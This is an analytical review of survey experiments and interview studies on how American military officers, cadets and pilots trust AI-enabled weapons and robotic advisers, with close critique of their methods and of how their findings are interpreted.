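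Every group, however, rated both trust and support, so the difference between the two questions should by itself produce a similar gap for all four types of warfare. It cannot explain why the gap appeared mostly for minotaur warfare. The most plausible explanation is that officers treated support as a question about adoption, and that the prospect of faster attacks raised their support without making them more confident in the machine. If so, the result is hardly paradoxical. Institutional pressure may also have contributed, but the experiment did not vary pressure and so offers no direct evidence of its effect.

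A follow-up study could separate these explanations by telling some officers that no rival has the system and others that the chief of staff opposes it. If support fell only in the first group, that would favour the explanation based on military advantage, whereas a fall in the second group would suggest deference. Researchers could also ask separately whether the country should buy the system and whether the officer would go on patrol with it, which would make the difference between the questions explicit.

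Lushenko uses the paradox to raise a much more alarming possibility, that officers might support giving AI some control of nuclear weapons at the tactical level even if they did not trust it. He concedes that the idea may seem outlandish and says it needs far more testing. A modest rise in support for tactical AI is very weak evidence of what officers would support for nuclear weapons, whose use is subject to a strong taboo and to the president's sole authority.

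### Moral obligation and fear of falling behind

Lushenko also found that, allowing for the level of decision and type of oversight in the scenario, officers who believed the United States has a moral obligation to use AI-enabled military technologies abroad reported more trust in them and more support for them. Lushenko suggests that these officers may be thinking of the good AI could do in humanitarian work or disaster relief, and that this helps them overcome their distrust.

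Trust was also higher among officers who thought the United States must adopt AI because other countries are adopting it, or risk losing an arms race. Lushenko calls this a "fear of missing out". More highly educated officers reported less trust, and those who thought military force necessary to maintain global order expressed more support. Both moral and instrumental attitudes were therefore associated with trust in the same group of officers.

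Lushenko randomly assigned the officers' scenarios, not their beliefs, so the associations do not show that a sense of moral obligation causes trust. Trust could easily cause the sense of obligation instead. Few people would think they had a duty to send a rescue drone that could not find survivors, so an officer who already expects AI to work is more likely to accept an obligation to use it. General enthusiasm for technology could also raise an officer's answers to all of these questions, even if none of the beliefs affected another.

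Officers who felt pressure from rivals trusted the technology more, which is similarly puzzling because such pressure is no evidence that a system works. Perhaps they wanted it to work because they thought their country would need it. It is at least as likely that they felt the pressure because they already thought AI was effective, since there is little reason to fear missing out on something useless. The link between pressure and trust also complicates the institutional explanation of the trust paradox. If fear of rivals led officers to support AI without trusting it, one might expect that fear to be associated with support but not with trust.

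Believing that there is a moral obligation to use AI is different from believing that AI is itself moral. An officer can hold that the United States ought to use AI to find earthquake victims while regarding the software as a tool with no morals. The belief is therefore a moral ground, but it concerns the use of AI rather than the system's own conduct.

The belief in an obligation to use AI abroad is also very general. An officer may hold it because AI would spare civilians, protect American troops or support allies who depend on American strength. The same officer might approve of AI in disaster relief and reject it in targeting. Answers to the question about obligation do not show which of these considerations was associated with trust. Lushenko's example of humanitarian work is his own interpretation.

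Lushenko gives the direction of these associations but not their size, so readers cannot tell from his account whether moral obligation or fear of rivals was more closely connected with trust. He also does not report whether each belief still predicted trust among officers who agreed about the other. If the same officers tended to hold both beliefs, one belief might account for most of the association.

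### Cadets and the idea of digital natives

The war college officers had years of service behind them. Many people assume that their juniors will take to AI more readily because they grew up with games and social media. Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, published online in Armed Forces & Society in October 2024, examines this assumption in a study of cadets.

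Lushenko summarised its main finding some months earlier, in the War College podcast he recorded with colleagues. He said that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. This implies that the cadets he and Sparrow surveyed trusted machine-directed fighting less than they trusted strategic AI. He added that cadets may be as much "digital immigrants" as digital natives. In his later paper, Lushenko cites the cadet study as evidence that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

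The senior officers supported minotaur warfare more than they trusted it, which Lushenko attributes to military culture. By contrast, he suggests that training could still raise both trust and support among the cadets. But he gave no figures on the podcast, so it is unclear how far the officers and cadets differed. He also didn't describe any training that the cadets had received. To show that training raises trust, researchers would have to train some cadets, leave others untrained and compare how much each group trusts the technology.

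Even a precisely measured difference between cadets and senior officers would be hard to explain, because the groups differ in age, rank, education and combat experience. Lushenko found that more educated officers trusted AI less, so cadets, who are still completing their first training, might be expected to trust it more. Today's cadets may grow doubtful as their careers advance if experience causes officers' doubts, or they may keep their present attitudes as colonels if those attitudes come from growing up with the technology. Surveying each group once cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but following the same cadets for fifteen or twenty years could.

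Sparrow objects to the idea that older officers should defer to the young on AI. In the podcast, he says that people who grow up with a technology may learn that earlier fears about it were foolish, or the fears may have been right and people no longer notice what they have lost because the technology is everywhere. Higher trust among younger personnel would be consistent with either explanation. Sparrow still thinks commanders need to know how younger people feel, because plans for AI can go wrong if senior leaders assume that everyone shares their attitudes.

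Training could also teach officers when to doubt AI. Lushenko describes an exercise at the War College in which instructors divided a class into three groups. One worked through a military planning process without AI, another used AI to check for anything the group had missed, and the last used AI from the start to write a policy. The exercise was not a controlled experiment, and Lushenko reports only the lesson the instructors drew from the students' feedback. The instructors concluded that people need experience and expertise to recognise when the AI's output is nonsense, and most cadets have had little time to acquire either.

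## Which features of an AI system raise or lower American officers' trust

An officer who gave the AI-general a low rating may have been worried about its errors, the civilians it might kill, or the lack of anyone to stop it. A single rating for a whole type of warfare cannot separate these worries. Lushenko separated them much better in another experiment at the same two colleges in October 2023. He described imaginary AI systems to officers, varied nine features at random, and measured how much each feature changed the officers' trust. Harm to civilians had by far the largest effect.

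Lushenko published the full results in January 2026. Two years earlier he had described them in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, which Brookings reprinted within a week. All three accounts are based on the same survey, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### How the experiment worked

Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, most aged 36 to 55. Each read about a large war in which US Army forces fighting an enemy of roughly equal strength adopt a new AI-enabled technology. The scenario then listed the circumstances and results of using the technology, with one entry for each of the nine features.

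Some features described the machine. It worked on the ground, in the air or in space, and was used to strike targets, collect intelligence, relay communications or protect troops. Its precision was moderate, substantial or maximum. People operated it manually, shared control with it (which Lushenko calls "mixed-initiative" autonomy) or left it fully autonomous. Other features described results, which were the number of civilian casualties, the number of friendly soldiers saved, and a low, medium or high contribution to the mission. The scenario also stated whether the technology was unregulated or subject to American or international regulation, and named another country that had adopted it (China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia).

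Software assigned the level of each feature at random, with every level equally likely. Very precise systems were therefore no more likely than imprecise ones to spare civilians or to have a human in control. If officers trusted the more precise systems more, precision was the reason, within sampling error.

Each officer rated nine scenarios from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), which produced more than 800 ratings. Lushenko converted these to a scale from 0 to 1, so each one-point step became 0.25. He adjusted his margins of error because ratings by the same person tend to be similar.

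In this kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, each officer gives a single rating to a whole package of features. Asking officers directly whether civilian deaths reduce their trust would encourage socially acceptable answers, and Lushenko argues that rating the features together reduces this pressure. The protection is probably weakest at the extremes, since an officer who reads that a system kills very large numbers of civilians can easily tell which answer is socially acceptable.

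To check whether officers were paying attention, he also showed them the same scenario before and after the other nine, and their answers agreed 87 percent of the time. He took completion times of between one and ten minutes as another sign of attention, but the lower limit is lenient. An officer who finished in two minutes had less than fifteen seconds for each scenario and its nine details.

### Marginal means and average effects

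The marginal mean, the simpler of the study's two statistics, is the average trust rating across all scenarios that share a given feature, whatever their other features. It was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems under shared control.

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in trust when one feature moves from a chosen baseline to another level while all the others vary at random. Shared control is the baseline for autonomy, so the calculation is

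AMCE of full autonomy = 0.59 − 0.68 = −0.09

Such effects are changes in the average trust rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. Officers rated their trust on a scale and did not make a yes-or-no choice. A fall of 0.09 is a little over a third of a point on the original five-point scale.

The table gives the main effects. Lushenko does not sort the features into moral and instrumental grounds, so the last column is a judgement about the most natural reason for caring about each one.

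| Feature | Change from the baseline | Effect on trust (0–1 scale) | Kind of ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to civilians | 0–2 casualties to the highest level | −0.31 | Mainly moral |
| Precision | Moderate to maximum | +0.11 | Mixed |
| Autonomy | Shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 | Mixed |
| Regulation | None to international | +0.09 | Mainly moral |
| Purpose | Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | Mixed |
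| Contribution to the mission | Medium to high | +0.05 | Instrumental |
| Soldiers saved | 0–2 to larger numbers | Clear only at about 200 | Mixed |
| Platform | Air to ground or space | No clear effect | Instrumental |
| Other adopters | Saudi Arabia to another country | No clear effect | Instrumental |

Precision is a mixed ground for trust, both moral and instrumental, because a system that identifies targets correctly kills fewer people by mistake and wastes fewer weapons. Saving soldiers' lives is also mixed, because a commander has a duty to care for them and needs them to fight.

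The marginal means for the features that made no difference were all around 0.65, or about 3.6 on the original scale, so officers leaned towards trust in the average scenario. The ratings show that the scepticism emphasised in the Modern War Institute article applied to particular kinds of system.

### Civilian deaths and the moral ground

When harm to civilians was at its highest level, average trust was 0.47, just below the midpoint of the scale. Adding back the effect of 0.31 puts it at about 0.78 when a system harmed no more than two civilians. One officer's comment mentions a system that could cause between one and two thousand civilian casualties, which suggests that the highest level was of that order. Strikingly, average trust fell only to about the midpoint. But some officers may have strongly distrusted these systems while others still trusted them, which an average would not show.

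Officers can also have an instrumental reason to avoid killing civilians because, as Lushenko notes, a long operation depends on the population's opinion of it. But each scenario stated the system's contribution to the mission separately, so officers could compare systems that helped the mission equally but harmed different numbers of civilians. Lushenko reports that officers gave lower ratings to any system that killed more than about twenty civilians, regardless of its contribution to the mission.

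This is good evidence that moral grounds affected their ratings, though an instrumental explanation is still possible. Officers may have taken a high death toll as a sign that the system did not work properly. The scenarios stated precision separately, but an officer who reads that a system has maximum precision and has harmed a thousand civilians may stop believing the claim about precision. Officers may also have considered consequences beyond a single mission, such as the loss of allies. These matter less in a war against an equally strong enemy than in a fight against insurgents, where the population's support can decide the outcome. They seem unlikely to explain an effect nearly three times as large as that of precision.

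### Soldiers saved and the ratio of lives

Trust was lower, averaging 0.58, when a system saved hardly any soldiers. Lushenko reports a small, statistically insignificant effect of 0.04 for the lowest level of protection. This is most likely the effect of saving about twenty soldiers, since saving 0–2 is the baseline. Officers responded more clearly when the number reached 200 to 220, roughly an infantry company. At about that number, he says, saving soldiers raised trust about as much as the same number of civilian casualties lowered it, although harm to civilians had more influence overall.

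Several officers explained their ratings in open comments. One distrusted any system that could cause one or two thousand civilian casualties to save zero to two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties "if it saves at least as many US soldiers." Another said that trust depended mainly on how estimated civilian deaths compared with estimated military deaths.

The first of these officers requires a system to save at least one soldier for each civilian it harms. This rule is partly moral, because it gives weight to civilian lives and permits no more than an even exchange. But it would also allow a system to harm 200 civilians to save 200 soldiers, or 2,000 to save 2,000. Anyone who thinks soldiers should accept extra danger to protect civilians would reject that exchange.

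The averages cannot show how many officers followed such a rule. To find out, Lushenko would have to test whether civilian harm has less effect on trust as the number of soldiers saved rises. The combinations he describes pair each kind of casualty with the system's contribution to the mission, not with the other kind. Officers typically trusted a system only when that contribution was high and the system saved more than 200 to 220 soldiers.

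Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, two scholars of the ethics of war, have argued that remote weapons wear away moral restraint, including the duty to take care of civilians. Lushenko thinks his results contradict them, because officers cared greatly about civilian harm and seemed to expect at least twenty or so friendly casualties in war. The claim about expected casualties is weak. The scenarios gave the number of soldiers the system saved but not the number who died, so a small response to saving twenty soldiers does not show that officers expected to lose twenty. The claim about civilian harm is better supported, but it concerns what officers say at a college, while Renic and Schwarz are worried about what happens to restraint once armed forces have used such weapons for years.

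### What the officers may have meant by trust

As in his other experiment, Lushenko defines trust in terms of expected performance rather than rightful conduct. He equates it with what Roff and Danks call predictability-based trust, the kind a soldier has in a rifle. He chose this definition partly because researchers can measure it in an experiment. It also resembles the Pentagon's definition.

The definition fits badly with his main result. An officer who knows that a system will harm more than a thousand civilians every time an army uses it can predict its performance perfectly. If trust means only confidence in that performance, the harm should not reduce the officer's trust at all. But in the experiment, harm to civilians reduced officers' trust more than anything else did.

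Lushenko could reply that officers expect a weapon to spare civilians, so a system that kills many has failed to perform as expected. That would save the definition, but it would also bring moral standards into it, because officers would be judging performance partly by what they think is right.

A simpler explanation is that the officers used the word "trust" more broadly than Lushenko did. They rated a system on a scale from strong distrust to strong trust, and an officer who thinks a weapon is immoral has reason to choose the bottom of that scale even if the weapon always works. The ratings therefore reflect moral grounds more than Lushenko's definition would allow. This makes them weaker evidence of expected performance, because a low rating could mean that the officer thought the system was unreliable or morally wrong.

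Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public and measured trust in a system's reliability separately from interpersonal trust. If researchers asked war college officers both kinds of question instead of one, they could see whether civilian deaths made the officers expect the system to perform worse or lowered their trust for some other reason.

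### Precision, control and strikes

Average trust was 0.59 for systems with moderate precision, 0.62 for those with substantial precision and 0.70 for those with maximum precision. Most of the gain came between substantial and maximum precision. Officers seem to have cared more about a system being as precise as possible than about it being somewhat better.

Officers trusted systems with shared control most and fully autonomous systems least, with manual systems in between and significantly different from both. They may have trusted manual systems less than shared control for an instrumental reason, since a person who has to do everything by hand gains little from the machine. A moral demand that somebody answer for each decision explains the low trust in full autonomy, but not why officers trusted manual systems less than shared control. Moral and instrumental grounds together fit the pattern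 better than either does alone.

The officers' comments also include both moral and instrumental grounds. One officer wrote that AI should never make the final decision to go ahead. Another said they could never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is", but accepted that it was a big part of the future. A third wanted strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" to be more than 95 percent accurate, and so would accept high accuracy in place of an accountable human.

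Officers' trust also depended on the system's purpose. Trust was 0.07 higher for collecting intelligence and 0.05 higher for protection than for strikes, although the result for protection is statistically weaker. When Lushenko looked at purpose and autonomy together, fully autonomous strikes lowered trust by 0.12, while shared control over communication relays or protection raised it by 0.11.

The Modern War Institute article describes the fall in trust for autonomous strikes as sharp. If the comparison is with strikes under shared control, as Lushenko's baselines imply, the fall is only 0.03 larger than the average effect of full autonomy across all purposes. Officers objected to autonomous strikes, but they were also wary of full autonomy in machines that do not kill, so worry about killing does not fully explain their distrust.

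### Regulation and approval by Congress

International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Lushenko emphasizes the word "international", and one officer wrote that international oversight mattered because it would ensure compliance with international law and not only American law. On average, though, the experiment gives little reason to think officers cared who regulated the technology. Trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference that is not statistically significant.

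The Modern War Institute article says that officers trust AI more when its use aligns with international law. This goes beyond what the scenarios described, because an army can break rules that apply to it. Officers may have assumed that a regulated system would also be lawful, in which case their ground was moral. They may equally have assumed that regulated systems are tested more strictly and therefore work better. Lushenko reports that officers preferred more regulation even when the system promised greater mission success.

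He also mentions a self-interested motive. Wide oversight can spread responsibility for unintended harm, and political approval may shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. An officer who wants this protection has a reason to prefer a regulated system, apart from whether the system is useful to the mission or right to use.

This motive may also help explain another of his findings. Officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI reported 0.14 more trust than others, a larger difference than any positive effect in the table. But Lushenko asked about this attitude after the scenarios and did not vary it at random, so his statement that authorisation by Congress "enhances" trust is too strong. Officers who already trusted AI may have been more inclined to endorse its approval. The result is also one of the least certain in the study, significant only at the 10 percent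 level.

### Platforms and rivals

Lushenko had expected officers to trust ground systems most, because ground combat is vivid and leaders tend to give weight to vivid information. He also drew on research by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, who had found that the soldiers who direct air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when troops on the ground were under fire. In his experiment, the platform made no meaningful difference to officers' trust, and one officer wrote that the domain was unimportant. The two findings are compatible because every system in Lushenko's scenarios used AI, and he did not compare any of them with a conventional aircraft.

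In Lushenko's other experiment, fear of rivals was associated with trust, but it was unclear whether one caused the other. In this experiment, he randomly varied which country also had the technology, and trust was about the same whether it was China, Russia or an ally. This makes it less likely that competition with a particular rival causes trust.

However, every scenario named another adopter, so no officer rated a system that only the United States had. The experiment shows that officers' trust depended little on who the other adopter was, but it cannot show whether having another adopter affected trust at all. Lushenko also measured only trust, so rivalry might still raise officers' support.

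A few officers gave reasons for trusting a technology less if a rival had adopted it. One reasoned that if China had adopted a technology, it might also have developed ways to counter it. This instrumental worry would lower trust, while a fear of falling behind would raise it. If some officers reacted in each way, the effects could cancel out in the average rating.

### Adding the effects together

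Suppose an army has an armed drone with moderate precision. A person shares control of it, it makes a medium contribution to the mission, it harms at most two civilians and nobody regulates it. The army then raises its precision to the maximum, increases its contribution to the mission to high and places it under international regulation. On Lushenko's estimates, trust should rise by

0.11 + 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.25

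which is one full point on the original scale. If the improved drone also harms civilians at the highest level, trust falls by 0.31. It ends 0.06 below where it started. All the improvements together do not make up for the civilian casualties.

This sum assumes that each effect stays the same whatever the other features are. Lushenko's results on autonomy and strikes suggest this is only roughly true. High precision might even lower officers' trust in a drone that kills a great many civilians, if the officers concluded that someone had targeted those civilians deliberately.

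The comparison also depends on the levels he chose. Civilian casualties ranged from almost none to a very large number, but the contribution to the mission varied only from medium to high. A system that rescued a failing campaign might gain far more than 0.05. Officers also did not clearly rate a system lower until it killed more than about twenty civilians, so the improved drone would probably be rated higher if it killed fewer than that.

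The difference of 0.06 is also fairly uncertain, because each marginal mean has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.03 or 0.04 on either side and the comparison uses four estimated effects. Switching the drone from strikes to intelligence collection would add 0.07 and turn the small loss into a tiny gain, but a drone that only collects intelligence is unlikely to harm so many people. The safer conclusion is that heavy civilian harm outweighs any other single feature by a wide margin.

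### Unlikely systems and uncertain effects

Because software combined the features at random, some officers read about systems that could hardly exist, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. Lushenko acknowledges this, but replies that military planners also work with uncertain information and that opaque AI adds to the uncertainty. He describes planning fairly, but this does not solve the statistical problem. His averages weight every combination equally, and strikes were only one of several purposes, so most scenarios with heavy civilian casualties were not about strikes. An army deciding whether to buy a targeting system would want to know how civilian harm affects trust in strike systems specifically.

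He also treats results as significant if they would arise by chance less than one time in ten, while many researchers require one in twenty. With more than twenty comparisons against a baseline, about two would pass his test by chance even if no feature had any effect. The results for civilian harm, maximum precision and full autonomy are far too strong for this to matter, since each would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The gain for protection, the association with congressional approval and officers' preference for shared control in intelligence collection passed only the looser test, so they could much more easily be due to chance.

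The sample also limits the results. In the Modern War Institute article, Lushenko calls it a convenience sample, like the one in his other experiment. The 2026 paper describes it as representative of the senior officers who attend the two colleges, which is true only if the officers who answered resemble their classmates. The 800 ratings make the estimates for these officers more precise, but they all came from fewer than 100 people in one month of 2023.

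### Battlefield technology or strategic decisions

In the 2026 paper's scenarios, officers read about an army using a new technology in a war that had already begun, with a platform, a degree of precision and a casualty count. None of the scenarios involved using AI to advise a president on whether to fight or to propose a strategy. They therefore poorly match the paper's description of its findings as evidence about AI for strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis.

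Lushenko's earlier descriptions of the survey match the scenarios better. In January 2024 he wrote for the Modern War Institute about trust in working alongside machines on the battlefield. ANU's *Battlefield Trust for Human-Machine Teaming* (2024), a notice for his June seminar in Canberra, describes the October 2023 survey without mentioning strategic decisions. By June 2025, in an abstract for a British conference, he was presenting the results as evidence about the "war-room".

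He defends the new description by arguing that officers' attitudes are "scalable". Senior officers have to connect tactical fights with campaigns and national aims, so they may judge AI by the same considerations at every level. He also cites research on senior British officers who, he says, considered largely similar factors at all levels. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment does not test it. Both his study with Sparrow and his other experiment at the war colleges suggest that the level of decision matters.

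The same considerations might matter at both levels, even if officers weigh them differently. An officer could care about civilian deaths at both levels, yet find it much harder to say what precision means for a machine that recommends a blockade. Lushenko suggests that researchers who doubt his argument should write scenarios explicitly about deterring an enemy or ending a war. Until someone does, the results are best read as evidence about trust in battlefield technology.

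### Cadets and the price of mission success

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. The cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. According to the Modern War Institute article, they trusted AI-enabled technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

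Lushenko takes this to mean that misplaced optimism does not explain the cadets' higher trust. They apparently accepted that a system would make mistakes and trusted it anyway because it helped to win. If so, an instrumental ground for trust made up for a partly moral weakness, since a system that misidentifies more targets is likely to attack more of the wrong people.

The article does not report how large these differences are, and the cadets may or may not have seen the trade-off in those terms. They may have thought of lower precision as a technical fault. The senior officers had served for decades and had more reason to know what a false positive from an armed system can lead to. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the word "precision" with the number of people a system had wrongly identified as enemies, and seeing whether cadets were still willing to accept the mistakes.

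## Cadets and pilots judging the morals of a machine

Lushenko's officers and cadets rated machines they had only read about. Another group of American cadets worked with an adviser, usually a robot, for three months and then received moral advice from it. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found in *Robots in the moral loop* that about half of the cadets with a robot changed their answer about whose lives to sacrifice in a war after reading its recommendation. A human adviser had almost the same effect on the others. Yet some cadets with a robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals.

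### Three months with a robotic adviser

The 62 cadets, whose average age was 19, were taking a course in military strategic studies. Tossell and colleagues randomly assigned 41 of them to work with a humanoid robot and 21 to work with a person. Both the robot and the person served as a "Socially Intelligent and Ethical Mission Assistant" and gave the same help in a realistic command-and-control exercise by gathering intelligence, checking targets and analysing threats.

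Most earlier experiments on moral advice from machines involved one short encounter in a laboratory. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI and called for more research that follows such teams over time. Roff and Danks hoped that joint training would teach soldiers what a weapon prioritises. But in this exercise the robot mainly supplied information. The cadets had three months to learn how useful it was, but probably had much less chance to learn about its moral priorities.

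After a final simulation, each cadet read about a war in which millions of people would die and chose one of five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians.

| Answer | Who is sacrificed | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
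| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets answered three times, first without advice. They then read a recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths, which favoured answer 5, and answered again. Before their third answer, the same adviser instead recommended minimising civilian deaths even though more soldiers would die, which favoured answer 1. The cadets explained their second and third answers in writing.

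Tossell and colleagues call the first recommendation utilitarian, because it aims at the best total outcome, and the second deontological, because it seems to rest on a duty to spare noncombatants. These labels are only approximate, since both recommendations named an outcome to aim for and neither gave the cadets a moral theory.

### How far the answers moved

Before receiving any advice, 61 percent of the cadets chose one of the three compromises, and the median answer was 2. After the first recommendation, the median rose to 3. Twenty of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49 percent) changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a person (48 percent).

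Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgments as effectively as people can. The two percentages are close, but the groups were small. The margin of error on the difference is, by a rough calculation, about 26 percentage points either way, so one kind of adviser could be considerably more persuasive than the other without the study detecting it.

The typical move, from answer 2 to answer 3, was also modest. It saves a million lives. Answer 4 leaves the total number of deaths unchanged but shifts some from soldiers to civilians. Answer 5 saves more lives, but every civilian dies. A cadet who wanted fewer deaths but would not give up on civilians altogether had good reason to stop at answer 3. One cadet thought that killing only civilians "would make me a monster" and so took the "next best option".

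The second recommendation undid most of this. The median fell back to 2, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again, including all ten with a human adviser and 18 of the 20 with a robot. Altogether, 34 cadets changed their answer at this stage, so about six of them had not done so after the first recommendation. All 34 moved towards sparing civilians. By the end, about two-thirds of the cadets had the same answer as at the start, almost a third were more protective of civilians, and one was less protective.

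Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation, 16 returned exactly to their starting point. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having integrated the new advice, with lasting changes to their moral stance. At least 13 of these 14 ended up more protective of civilians than when they started, since only one cadet in the whole study ended up less protective. Their changes are therefore not evidence that the robot or the human adviser permanently persuaded them to count total deaths. Any lasting influence came almost entirely from the second recommendation, and "lasting" means only that nobody gave the cadets more advice afterwards.

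Tossell and colleagues call the return a "moral rebound", in which people comply at first and then reassert their own values. Many cadets went back to exactly their original answer, which supports this reading. But the cadets may simply have followed whichever recommendation came last, and the study cannot rule this out because everyone received the two in the same order. If another group had read the advice about civilians first and the advice about total deaths second, a rebound would again have taken them back towards their first answers, while deference to the latest advice would have left them more willing to sacrifice civilians.

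### What the cadets wrote about the robot

Two researchers sorted the 101 written explanations by theme and agreed closely. An explanation could contain several themes. The table shows the share of cadets in each group who mentioned each theme.

| Theme | Robot, after first advice | Robot, after second | Human, after first advice | Human, after second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest total deaths | 49% | 22% | 43% | 38% |
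| Protecting civilians | 34% | 59% | 29% | 52% |
| Soldiers' duty to bear the risk | 15% | 29% | 14% | 29% |
| Trust or distrust of the adviser | 20% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

Most cadets explained their answers by talking about the people who would die. Several wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. Statements that they were just doing what the adviser wanted never exceeded 8 percent of the explanations, and were no more common with one kind of adviser than with the other.

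The cadets who did discuss the robot clearly distinguished its usefulness from its morals. One found it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. Another did not completely trust its moral reasoning but thought it probably had decent information behind its suggestion. A third wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." These cadets had an instrumental ground for trusting the robot as a source of intelligence, but they denied that its moral understanding gave them a further ground.

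Cadets with a human adviser could be just as dismissive. One called him an idiot, and another could not remember who he was. But none of them questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning, whereas several cadets seemed to think that the robot had no moral views.

Tossell and colleagues go further and suggest that cadets processed the robot's advice analytically, by counting lives, while human advice engaged social and emotional reasoning. The evidence for this is weak. After the first recommendation, almost the same proportion of cadets mentioned total deaths in both groups: 20 of the 41 with a robot and 9 of the 21 with a person. Tossell and colleagues also treat the fall in the last row of the table as a decline in reliance on the adviser. That row counts expressions of both trust and distrust, so the fall shows only that fewer cadets mentioned either.

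### Moral advice without moral authority

Cadets may have taken moral advice from a robot they thought had no morals partly because advice can draw attention to a reason, which can then persuade on its own. Suppose a cadet at first thinks only about sparing civilians. A spreadsheet that sorted the five answers by total deaths might make her notice that answer 2 leads to a million more deaths than answer 3, and she might change her mind without treating the spreadsheet as a moral authority. The robot's recommendation could have worked the same way. The table of answers already listed the death tolls, so the recommendation gave cadets no new facts, but it could have changed which ones they focused on.

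Tossell and colleagues draw a related distinction between moral trust, which is a willingness to endorse the values one attributes to an adviser, and epistemic trust, which is reliance on the adviser's better information or reasoning. After three months of useful intelligence work, a cadet might reasonably have had epistemic trust in the robot. That trust should have mattered little here, because the disagreement was about whose lives to put first and the robot had no special information about that. But people who are used to relying on an assistant for one kind of question may start relying on it for another, especially if the same assistant answers both.

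A simpler explanation is that being asked the same question again, just after reading a recommendation, suggests to people that they should reconsider. An unsigned note might have changed the cadets' answers just as much. The study had no group that received anonymous advice, or that answered three times without advice, so it cannot show how much the source mattered. It also had no group that first met the robot on the day of the dilemma, and Tossell and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the three months is unclear.

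The distrustful cadets may not have been the ones who changed their answers. The article gives group totals for the answers and quotes some of the explanations, but it does not compare how far the sceptics moved with how far everyone else did. At least one cadet who cited distrust of the robot's morals refused to move at first. Only eight cadets in the robot group mentioned trust after the first recommendation, so such a comparison would have been very uncertain anyway. The study does show that the robot group, which included open sceptics, moved about as much as a group whose members never questioned their adviser's capacity for moral thought.

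In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff also found that moral advice from AI and from humans had comparable influence. Participants received advice, with an explanation, on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others. Deontological advice reliably influenced their choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. The cadets, however, responded to utilitarian advice. Sacrificial dilemmas usually offer only two options, to sacrifice someone or refuse, whereas the cadets could take one step towards fewer deaths without accepting the killing of every civilian.

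Advice can probably change a stated moral judgment even when people do not regard its source as a moral authority, because they can accept the reason while rejecting the adviser. An officer who says that she would never let a computer make her moral decisions may therefore be sincere and still be influenced by what it recommends. Training her to distrust the machine's morals may protect her less than showing her the competing considerations together, which Tossell and colleagues recommend. In their study, each cadet saw one consideration at a time and tended to move towards it.

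The dilemma was far from any decision a nineteen-year-old cadet will face. Nobody in it fired a weapon, the deaths ran into the millions, and the advice came as text, even for cadets who had spent months with a talking robot. The answers are a much weaker form of reliance on advice than acting on it in an operation.

### Pilots as parents of an immature machine

The cadets were judging advice, but a machine can also act wrongly itself. For *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers had prepared topics but could follow up on answers. The researchers then looked for themes across the interviews.

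The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and an unethical act might not make them trust it less. Such an act would probably reduce their trust once they felt the machine had matured.

An autonomous aircraft that accompanies a pilot might, on its third training flight, drop a practice bomb on a target with simulated civilians nearby. The pilot may conclude that the aircraft has not yet learned what to avoid and that she should have supervised it more closely. If the same aircraft does this after two years and hundreds of flights, she can no longer blame inexperience, and it looks like this is how the machine behaves.

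A pilot can judge a machine's early and late failures differently without blaming it as she would blame a person. An early failure is weak evidence of how the system will behave after more training, and a late failure is much stronger evidence, so a pilot who cared only about prediction would have reason to forgive the early one more readily. Talk of parents and children suggests a warmer attitude, which the pilots may have felt, but in moral terms they describe treating an immature machine's misconduct as a lack of skill. At that stage, the moral ground for accepting the machine is the pilot's own supervision. It shifts to the machine's conduct only as she starts to leave the machine unsupervised.

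The arrangement depends on the pilot knowing when the machine has matured. Children show familiar signs of maturity, but a machine can be superb at formation flying and still be unable to recognise a hospital. A pilot who judges its maturity from its flying may therefore stop supervising its targeting too soon. Conversely, a unit that keeps thinking of a system as immature may go on excusing conduct for which the system should be grounded.

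*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, a study from Western Sydney University, offers a loose parallel. It found that people trusted lower-ranking teammates more than higher-ranking ones. When a shared task failed, they also blamed human-like teammates less if those teammates ranked lower. Rank differs from maturity, but in both cases people seem to expect less of a subordinate and blame it less for failing.

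Lopez and colleagues also asked what would restore trust after a mature machine had acted unethically. The pilots said they would want to understand how it had processed the situation, but worried that they would not be able to. They would also expect some sign that it was improving or planned to improve. Understanding could be a particular problem with advanced systems, if they are harder to explain, because those are the machines from which the pilots would most want an explanation.

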